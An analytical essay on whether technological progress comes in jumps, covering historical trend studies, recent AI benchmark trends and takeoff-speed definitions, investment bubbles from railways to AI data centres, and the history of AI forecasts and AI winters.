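The Royal Navy's largest warships grew from under 2,000 tons around 1700 to nearly 9,000 in 1867, in an old measure of cargo capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* lists eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress, based on the usual straight-line and exponential trends. The largest, 77 years, came with HMS *Warrior* of 1860, one of the first two warships with both armour plate and an iron hull. The jumps nearly vanish if the researchers assume a different kind of trend.

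But the warships' size followed a hyperbola better than an exponential curve. An exponential curve always takes the same time to double, whereas on a hyperbola each doubling takes less time than the last, until the curve rises to infinity at a definite date. The researchers used

tonnage = (1/(*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3),

where *c* and *d* are constants. The date at which this curve becomes infinite is about 1869. If such a curve passes through the largest warship of 1795, at 2,351 tons, it gives about 3,180 tons for 1839 and 3,840 for 1852. The real ships measured 3,104 and 3,759. On this trend no warship was ten years early, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from 416 years to 11. The curve does not reach that ship's 22,990 tons until about a month before it becomes infinite.

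The hyperbola that removes the jumps also predicts infinitely large ships in 1869, whereas shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern*. The curve still fairly describes what a careful observer in 1855 would have seen, and the study's method requires nothing more of a trend. One of the ten large jumps counts as a jump only if the hyperbola is rejected.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, checked two cases independently and also found that the size of a jump depends on the measure and the trend chosen. His *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the *Great Eastern* 41 years ahead of trend in length, a much smaller lead than in tonnage. For the fastest journeys around the world, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of a straight-line trend in journey time and 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm. The logarithm suits these data better because the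 straight line eventually predicts negative journey times.

The number of jumps researchers find depends partly on what they choose to measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) finds six jumps of more than ten years in the height reached by any man-made object. Its *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), which counts only heights that people reached, finds one, Gagarin's, of 23 years. Errors are also easy to make in work this broad. Grace wrote, for example, that the record before the Paris Gun was about a mile, but the group's own table includes a balloon that rose 7,280 metres in 1803. She expects many such small mistakes, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten large jumps.

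### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump raises the level of a technology once, whereas a growth-rate change is a lasting change in how fast it improves. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp growth-rate change, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material conducted electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it.

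Part of the pattern comes from how jumps are calculated. If progress becomes *k* times as fast, and the next record comes *T* years after the last, the new record represents *kT* years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the *T* years that passed gives a jump of (*k* − 1)*T* years, even though there was no sudden advance. For example, the number of books that western Europe produced doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, so *k* is about 2.4. Because the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, the change of pace alone would appear as a jump of about 70 or 140 years.

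Some of the jumps are too large for this explanation. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of the trend, although the previous record had been set only a year earlier. Other jumps were not followed by further progress for a long time. The *Great Eastern* had no successors for decades, and Egyptian builders went from the 62 metres of Djoser's pyramid to 146 metres in about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

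AI capabilities recently began to grow faster, with hardly any jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its combined index, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of "thinking" models.

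If a new best model appears every three months, this acceleration amounts to a jump of less than three months by the formula above, which nobody would notice. But the effect accumulates, and by September 2026 the best systems were about two years ahead of where the old pace would have taken them. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the estimate of the old pace may be somewhat wrong.

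### Are recent AI results jumps?

AI Impacts looked at two AI trends, one of them in chess, and found no jump equal to ten years' progress in either. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The rating rose so steadily that a jump of four years' progress in 2008 stands out, and part of that jump came from the testers' switch to faster computers.

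In ImageNet, a yearly image recognition contest, programs label photographs. Every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of them in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up the method, mislabelled only 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that it was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. By contrast, *Performance trends in AI* (2017) concludes that deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet, was clearly a discontinuous advance over other methods.

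The test's limits help to explain this disagreement. The best error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, about four years of progress in one year, which is a jump of about three years ahead of the straight-line trend. Even a program that made no mistakes would have been just under ten years ahead, so the contest could not have recorded a ten-year jump. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence about AI.

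Recent models fit Epoch's trend closely. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 15 points a year the best score would reach about 166 thirteen months later. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167, less than a month ahead of the trend. Epoch AI more recently estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which would make Astra about two months early. Epoch's margin of error for a single model can be several points wide, so either lead could be due to chance.

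Scores on a single test can jump much more abruptly than an average of many tests, because the average dilutes a leap in any one of them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI system into small game-like environments where it must work out the rules. People can solve all of these environments. The best system scored 0.5 percent at release, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). According to its later posts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September.

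The study's formulas give opposite results for this rise. On a linear trend, the score had been growing by 7.4 points a month, so Astra's 32.5-point gain in six weeks equaled more than four months of progress, and Astra was about three months early. On an exponential trend, the score had grown sixtyfold in four months but only doubled in the next six weeks, so Astra was slightly late.

Neither curve suits a score that can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. A better one is the logistic curve, which also describes how products spread. Suppose a test's tasks are all about equally hard, with difficulty *d*, and a system has ability *a*. Its expected score *S* is then

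*S* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))), so ln(*S*/(1 − *S*)) = *a* − *d*.

While *a* is far below *d*, even large improvements in ability barely lift the score above zero. As *a* passes *d*, improvements of the same size raise the score very quickly. Once *a* is well above *d*, the score levels off near 100 percent, and further progress no longer shows up in it.

| 2026 | Best system | Score | Ability relative to difficulty |
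|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

By this calculation, ability rose by 1.1 units a month from March to July and by 1.0 a month from July to September. Steady progress would produce this kind of leap in scores on such a test. Three data points are too few to prove that progress was steady, and the pace before March is unknown. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, so that difference doesn't reflect progress over time.

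New tests are especially likely to show such leaps. Their designers usually choose tasks that current systems fail, so the first scores are near zero. If progress continues, scores then rise steeply. Similarly, the Atlantic record did not include aeroplanes until they could fly the whole way. The rise in scores can still matter in practice, since a firm whose work resembled the test's tasks would have found AI useless in March and often useful by September.

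Years are also a poor unit for measuring jumps in a field that moves this fast. A ten-year jump on Epoch's index would be 150 points, but GPT-6 Astra scores only 41 points above GPT-4, which scored about 126 in 2023. An AI company could therefore make an advance as large as all the progress since GPT-4 in a single day, and the study would not count it as even a moderate jump. AI Impacts chose its thresholds for trends such as the length of bridges, where a century of progress may mean a bridge twice as long. For AI, one or two years would be a better threshold for alarm.

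### Continuous progress can be fast

Continuous progress can be fast, although people who argue about whether AI will leap often treat "continuous" as another word for "slow". In the study's worked example, the imaginary technology makes its 95-year jump by going from 600 units to 800 in five years. A technology that also starts at 600 but steadily doubles every year reaches 19,200 in the same period. METR's time horizon resembles the doubling technology. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that it was doubling roughly every four months, which multiplies it by eight in a year without any jump.

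The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the distinction between slow and fast takeoff precise in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

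Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely, because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before the best one, and many people would be working to make weaker AI systems profitable. The economic effects would then begin earlier than in a sudden takeoff, since the weaker systems would already be changing the economy before the strongest arrived. His expectation fits the study's finding that jumps cluster in features few people were trying to improve. The atomic bomb is an exception, because governments badly wanted better explosives and yet no slightly worse atomic bomb came first.

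Gradual growth would not necessarily give governments much warning, either. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. An economy that grew by 3 percent a year for three years, 83 percent in the fourth and 100 percent in the fifth would meet that definition, but its growth figures would look normal until the fourth year.

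## Hype cycles and investment bubbles

A technology company's share price can double or halve while its engineers' progress stays exactly on trend, because investors pay for the profits they expect over decades. Many people expect a crash in AI shares, and some would take one as proof that AI had failed. Past booms are good evidence for expecting a crash, but poor evidence that one would mean the technology had failed.

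### How expectations feed on themselves

Sociologists who study expectations hold that a promise changes behaviour whether or not it comes true. Researchers promise that a new technique will cure a disease or cut costs, and sponsors fund them and set deadlines for results. Rivals who see the money fear being left out, so they join, and their arrival persuades others that the promise is sound. If the results come late, everyone has a reason to leave at the same time.

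A company can sensibly join a boom that it expects to end badly. Suppose four firms each have a business worth $1 trillion, and each sees a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy the business of any firm that has not spent $100 billion on it. Staying out costs each firm $200 billion on average, so all four spend the money, even though they have an 80 percent chance of wasting a combined $400 billion. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, similarly told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much.

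In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. They found that the peaks in expectations and the disappointments that followed differed from case to case. The sudden improvement in superconductors in 1987 was also one of the ten large jumps identified by AI Impacts.

### Testing Gartner's curve

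The American consulting firm Gartner has sold a much simpler picture since 1995. Its "hype cycle" plots expectations over time. They rise after a breakthrough to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", fall into a "Trough of Disillusionment", and then climb gently to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary productive use. Every year Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place dozens of technologies on the curve. They publish no formula that an outsider could apply, though Gartner calls the result "an objective map".

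Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, pointed out that Gartner's hype cycle curve combines two theories, one about waves of enthusiasm and one about the S-shaped improvement of a technology. Enthusiasm and performance can move in opposite directions. They then tracked how technologies moved along the curve in Gartner's energy reports from 2003 to 2009. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, repeated the exercise with Gartner's own databases and found that the reports did not fit the model consistently.

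The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's main yearly chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the typical technology does not follow the hype cycle curve. He argued that people think it does because they remember the technologies that survived. In his essay, also published in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), he noted that "emergent computing", an entry on the first chart, had vanished from public view, while speech recognition, which had looked almost ready in 1995, took decades longer. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the chart in 2006, already past both the peak and the trough.

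The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. These figures imply that, of every 100 technologies, about 50 enter the trough, 20 recover and 30 disappear. An investor who owns shares in a technology now in the trough therefore has about a 40 percent chance of seeing it recover. Looking back only at technologies still in use makes recovery seem certain, because it leaves out the 30 that disappeared.

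Generative AI shows that a technology's position on Gartner's hype curve can be a poor guide to demand. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* reported that Gartner had placed it past the peak in June 2024, in the same report that described investment in AI as at a new high. A year later Gartner put it in the trough. The average company had spent about $1.9 million on it, and fewer than 30 percent of managers in charge of AI thought their chief executives were satisfied, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025). Yet the revenue of the companies that sell it has multiplied since then. Gartner may still have judged its clients' mood correctly.

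In the latest edition, the excitement has moved to AI agents. Gartner (2026) finds that 17 percent of organisations have deployed them and that more than 60 percent expect to within two years. It also predicts that firms will cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Agents could still succeed even if that prediction is right, since a firm that tries five uses and keeps three has cancelled 40 percent of its projects.

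### Perez's surges

In a 2002 book, the Venezuelan-British economist Carlota Perez argued that capitalism goes through a technological revolution about every half-century, each with two halves separated by a crash. During "installation", which lasts two or three decades, financiers invest heavily in new industries and infrastructure, inequality grows, and a bubble forms. After the bubble bursts, "deployment" begins, a golden age of similar length in which governments restrain finance and people throughout the economy learn to use what the bubble funded. Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, dates the revolutions as follows.

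| Revolution | Began | Bubble | Crash and recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | British growth after 1800 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | London's lending to Argentina, Australia and the US | 1890–95 | Belle Époque |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | The 1920s | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | 1945 to about 1970 |
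| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | Dot-com shares, then housing and credit | from 2007 | still to come |

The first four crashes came 22, 19, 15 and 21 years after their revolutions began. The fifth doesn't fit this pattern, and Perez has changed its date. CIO Insight's *Talkin' 'bout Information Revolutions* places the halfway point of the computer age at the fall of the NASDAQ, the American stock exchange where most technology companies are listed. After the banking crisis, Perez's *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009) treated the NASDAQ and banking collapses as two stages of a single event, equivalent to the 1929 crash. The expected golden age still did not follow. According to Perez's *Articles and Blogs* page, a 2022 post attributed the delay mainly to China and to a global financial system that had become disconnected from production.

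In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI is not a sixth revolution, because a revolution needs a whole cluster of related technologies, usually with a cheap input and new infrastructure, and AI depends on the chips and networks of the fifth. She compares it to plastics in the 1930s, which spread through every industry during the age of mass production. She likewise places electricity within the age of steel. That placement is hard to reconcile with the factory statistics, since electric motors gave their largest boost to productivity in the 1920s, when, in her scheme, the next revolution, mass production, was already in its bubble.

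In August 2025 Carlota Perez told the Financial Times, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," in a column that The Irish Times ran as *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). She has studied only four completed cases, and she chose the dates herself. Her theory also allows the recession between the crash and the golden age to last as long as governments fail to act, so no delay, however long, could refute it. The theory describes well how speculators can accidentally finance useful infrastructure, but it is a poor guide to timing.

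### Which inventions attract bubbles

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) covers 88 major technologies over about 150 years, whether or not they attracted speculators. Most books on bubbles examine only bubbles, which makes it impossible to tell what causes them. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that four conditions made a bubble more likely: nobody knew how the technology would make money, investors could buy shares in firms that focused almost entirely on it, many novices were in the market, and the technology made a good story.

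Aircraft met all four conditions in the late 1920s. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 gave share promoters a compelling story, ordinary Americans were buying shares for the first time, and several aircraft makers were listed on the stock exchange. Their shares soared and then collapsed after 1929. Nylon, which the chemical company DuPont announced in 1938, was also a great success, but investors could bet on it only by buying shares in the whole company.

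Goldfarb told Wired in October 2025 that AI scored eight on their scale of zero to eight. It was debatable whether investors could bet on AI alone, because the public could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and firms such as Google and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, came closest. The scoring also depends on judgement, and knowing what happened in 1929 makes it easier to see that investors were uncertain in 1927. Still, their sample includes technologies that had no bubble, and Perez's does not. The score is a reason to expect share prices to fall at some point, but it does not indicate whether the technology will work, since aircraft and radio both had bubbles and both worked.

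### The railway mania of the 1840s

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has reconstructed the British railway mania of the 1840s from newspapers, company reports and parliamentary papers. Britain had already gone through a burst of railway speculation in the 1830s. Critics called it madness, but it ended up paying its investors well. By 1844 the best lines were paying dividends of about 10 percent, and the public, expecting similar returns, subscribed to hundreds of new companies.

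During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, an investor could often get a £20 share for a £2 deposit, and the company would call for the other £18 as building went on. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 and had fallen by about two-thirds by 1850, but construction kept rising for two years after the peak because shareholders still owed the instalments. In 1847 the companies spent around £44 million on building, about 7 percent of Britain's output that year.

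By the end of 1850 investors had put about £240 million into British and Irish railways. That year the railways took in £13.2 million from passengers and freight. If running them cost half of that, £6.6 million was left, a return of 2.8 percent. Government bonds paid slightly more and carried almost no risk. To earn the 10 percent investors hoped for, or £24 million, the railways would have needed to take in £48 million, roughly 8 percent of national output. Their revenue did not reach £48 million until the early 1870s, by which time their capital had more than doubled.

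Odlyzko argues that investors could have done a calculation of this kind at the time, as some critics did. Promoters forecast each line's traffic separately, often by counting the coaches and carts on the existing road and assuming that a railway would multiply that traffic. This method had worked for the first lines between big cities, but it could not work for hundreds of lines at once, many of them between small towns or beside an existing railway.

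Britain's railway network still grew from about 2,200 miles at the end of 1844 to 6,600 six years later, and the number of journeys more than doubled. Gary Hawke, who applied Fogel's "social saving" method to England and Wales, put the benefit of railways by 1865 at as much as a tenth of national income. Passengers and shippers received most of it. But the building was wasteful. The economic historian Mark Casson calculated that a planned network of 13,000 miles could have done the work of the 20,000 that Britain eventually had.

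### The dot-com crash

Odlyzko had already found a similar error in claims about internet traffic. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and their investors repeated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which it had done only briefly, around 1995. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman estimated that by the end of the decade it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 2,000, while doubling once a year multiplies it by eight. Companies laid cable for growth closer to the faster rate, and in 2002 only a few percent of the optical fibre in the United States carried any data.

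Internet traffic was growing fast, eightfold in three years, but investors lost money because they had paid for even faster growth. The NASDAQ index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak for fifteen years. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value in the crash. Yet American online retail sales rose from $28 billion to $45 billion between 2000 and 2002, according to the Census Bureau, and have since passed $1 trillion.

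### AI spending in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 The Irish Times projected that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would spend $750 billion on data centres over two years. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies' capital spending was $410 billion in 2025 and that they planned about $725 billion for 2026. The total of $1.1 trillion is well above the earlier projection, though some of it goes on warehouses and ordinary computing. The 2026 figure equals a little over 2 percent of American output. As a share of the economy, that is about twice what telecommunications companies spent at the peak in 2000 and less than a third of what was spent on railways in 1847.

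AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than railway revenue did, which took five years to double. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its latest monthly revenue times twelve, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, the two companies' annualised revenue is at least $105 billion. Much of this goes to the cloud companies that rent them computers, so adding it to the cloud companies' own AI revenue would count that money twice.

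Whether that is enough depends heavily on how long the chips last. Suppose three-fifths of the $725 billion, or $435 billion, buys chips and servers, and the rest buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty years.

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost of chips | Yearly cost of buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $73 billion | $15 billion | $87 billion |
| 5 years | $87 billion | $15 billion | $102 billion |
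| 3 years | $145 billion | $15 billion | $160 billion |

The companies' accounts mostly assume that the chips last five or six years. Sceptics argue for three, because each new generation of chips makes the last one expensive to run by comparison. These sums cover only the recovery of a single year's spending. They leave out electricity, staff and any profit, and the companies will have to recover what they spend in 2025 and 2027 as well. But the four firms also use the chips to improve their own advertising and search, which brings in money that no AI company reports. Today's revenue would not cover the bill, but it would if it doubled once or twice more before the chips wore out.

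An AI crash would leave less for later users than the railway and fibre crashes did, because chips lose their value quickly. The owner of a failed railway in 1850 could sell it cheaply to someone who would still be running trains on it in 1900, and fibre from 1999 carried video in 2010. A chip from 2026 will be nearly worthless by the mid-2030s, so AI investors cannot wait twenty years for demand to catch up. The buildings, their power connections, the trained models and the methods for making them would remain. The short life of chips also means that a glut would clear in a few years once companies stopped buying, whereas unused fibre held down prices for much longer.

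There is no sign of a glut yet. Fibre lay unused in 2002, while Gartner describes growing pressure on computing capacity in 2026, and delays in connecting to the grid are holding up new data centres. The buyers are also richer than railway shareholders were. The four companies have paid for most of their spending from profits, though they have begun to borrow heavily, and Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. Smaller firms that borrow to build data centres for one or two AI customers probably have the weakest finances. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some investors are likely to lose a lot of money.

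### Prices and what they measure

A delay alone can cause prices to fall. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year forever, starting next year, and want a 10 percent return. They will pay $100 billion for it. If they learn that the same profits will start eight years later than that, they will pay $100 billion/1.1⁸, or about $47 billion. The company loses more than half its value, even though investors still expect its product to do the same things eventually.

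Share prices can also fall because a technology has improved. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors had just noticed that DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply, and they feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. If competition keeps driving down the price of AI, users could gain a great deal while shareholders get little, as happened with the railways. A crash would be evidence that AI was weaker than expected only if bad news about its abilities set it off, such as new models no longer improving on independent tests, and those tests would then be better evidence than the share prices.

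A crash could still delay AI. Developers improve AI systems partly by using more computing power each year, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some of it with investors' money. If funding fell sharply, as it did in the periods known as AI winters, the next generation of systems would come later. The length of the delay would depend on how much work could continue using existing chips and the profits of the largest firms. British railway companies cut their building sharply after 1847, but still opened almost 4,000 more miles of line in the 1850s.

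## Seventy years of promises about machine intelligence

Researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and many people take the results as a warning about today's promises. The usual history describes two "AI winters", one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, retold this history in five essays published between 2023 and 2025 in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. He concluded that the winter of the 1970s never happened and that the later one lasted about twenty years.

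### A name that attracted money

John McCarthy, a young professor at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 in a proposal for a summer workshop. In *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh argues that the term worked as a brand, helping a few researchers at elite universities win support by connecting their work on logic puzzles and board games to a grand goal. People were already calling computers intelligent. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949) counted any machine that handled information flexibly as a thinking machine, including a home-made device with two light bulbs. But McCarthy's colleagues reserved "thinking" for things that were still hard to program, such as learning and using language.

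This choice meant that a subject was no longer part of AI once programmers mastered it. Phones can now beat grandmasters at chess, and most people have decided that chess doesn't need intelligence. Daniel Kelly, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on the field's founders, notes that people hailed some programs as a first step towards AI and a decade later regarded them as ordinary software. Promises about AI are therefore hard to score, because people may stop counting a success after somebody achieves it.

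Most of the early money for AI came from the American military. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), founded in 1958, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, credits this to promises that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, made in 1958. But J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, doesn't seem to have shared their confidence. He wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but that it could also be 10 years or 500. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) puts more weight on Licklider's connections. He had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sent it a great deal of ARPA's money without formal competition, and later rejoined its faculty.

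### What Simon and Minsky forecast

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many famous predictions to their original sources for a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust new predictions. Some of the best known appear below, with the date by which each should have come true.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late |
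| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine will design better machines, and science will advance explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Researchers will have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | Within a generation, or about 1997 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it) | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1973–78 | Missed |
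| John McCarthy, 1977 | AI will need conceptual breakthroughs and take five to 500 years | 1982–2477 | Still open |

Simon also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value by 1967. The mathematician Richard Bellman called such statements magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that scientists had a duty to alert the public to developments only a decade away.

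Muehlhauser thinks that people often exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast. Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but he also expected people to keep many jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does a clerk's work at a tenth of what a person costs and a gardener's work at half. If machines are scarce, firms will use them as clerks and hire people as gardeners. This qualifies Simon's forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines could do. Haigh quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon gave "much less than 25 years" for the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations". The popular account of what Simon expected machines to be capable of therefore seems right.

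The charge of overconfidence is less fair to Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy. In 1961 he wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", which is optimistic but hedged. The much bolder 1970 forecast comes from a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach. Minsky denied having said it, and Darrach was not a careful reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's joke that AI would take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. Minsky did make the 1967 forecast, which was wrong.

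Simon and Minsky were not typical. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field answered a survey about when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. The 42 percent who chose a date after 2022 turned out to be right. Some respondents had probably become more cautious after the disappointments of the 1960s, so the survey doesn't show what the field believed in 1960.

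### Did the 1970s bring an AI winter?

The case for a first AI winter begins with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill opposed ambitious work on general machine intelligence, and the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. ARPA cut its AI spending in the same period. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered researchers "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". They had promised ARPA too much and were afraid to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Moravec said ARPA then cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

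Haigh doubts that broken promises explain all this. The council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress grew worried during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA from funding research with no direct military use. The rule also applied to graphics and networking researchers who depended on ARPA.

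Haigh then found that the AI community had grown during the supposed winter. The ACM's special interest group on AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by about 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and about 23 percent a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent in total between 1969 and 1978. Books also mentioned "artificial intelligence" more and more often throughout the decade.

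AI courses spread too, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum listed AI as one advanced option among 22 courses. By 1991 it was one of ten subjects every computer science student should study, though for only nine lecture hours. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, so AI was gaining a larger audience.

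Membership figures don't measure funding or confidence, and a student could join a special interest group cheaply. Quite possibly, a few famous laboratories suffered badly while the field grew everywhere else. Haigh suggests this and points out that people from the famous laboratories wrote the memoirs. Garvey, like many others, still accepts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. The disagreement is partly about whether "AI" should mean a few rich laboratories or a whole research community.

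### Expert systems and the threat from Japan

Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum gave up on general reasoning and tried to capture what specialists know. To build one of his "expert systems", an engineer might interview a doctor and turn her answers into rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule that had caused it, and went back to the doctor for a correction. The best-known commercial system, XCON, started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into lists of compatible parts. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

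Feigenbaum also needed sponsors, and Garvey argues that he got them by warning of a threat from Japan. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan to develop new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised it at a conference in Tokyo, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn against it. His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck claimed that Japan would use AI to become the world's dominant industrial power. The project was basic research, with no planned commercial products. American officials nevertheless responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme, and Europe followed with $1.5 billion over five years. Fear of a rival's AI programme can therefore start a race even when the threat is imaginary. Companies also contributed to the boom by buying expert systems to save money.

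In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that within five years the government's self-driving vehicles might fail, AI start-ups might close and funders might desert the field. He said some colleagues called this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. DARPA, formerly ARPA, abandoned its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards.

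Haigh blames the collapse mainly on upkeep. Firms that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. Digital Equipment had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. Even at $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, far less than the savings the company claimed. Expert systems could evidently save a large firm money on a complicated task repeated thousands of times. But few firms had such a task, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. Relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories in this period, became standard in business because ordinary programmers could learn to use them.

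### Progress under other names

*Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes the slump that followed. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010, though four of the field's founders had won it in its first decade. Universities kept teaching AI, but grants were harder to get.

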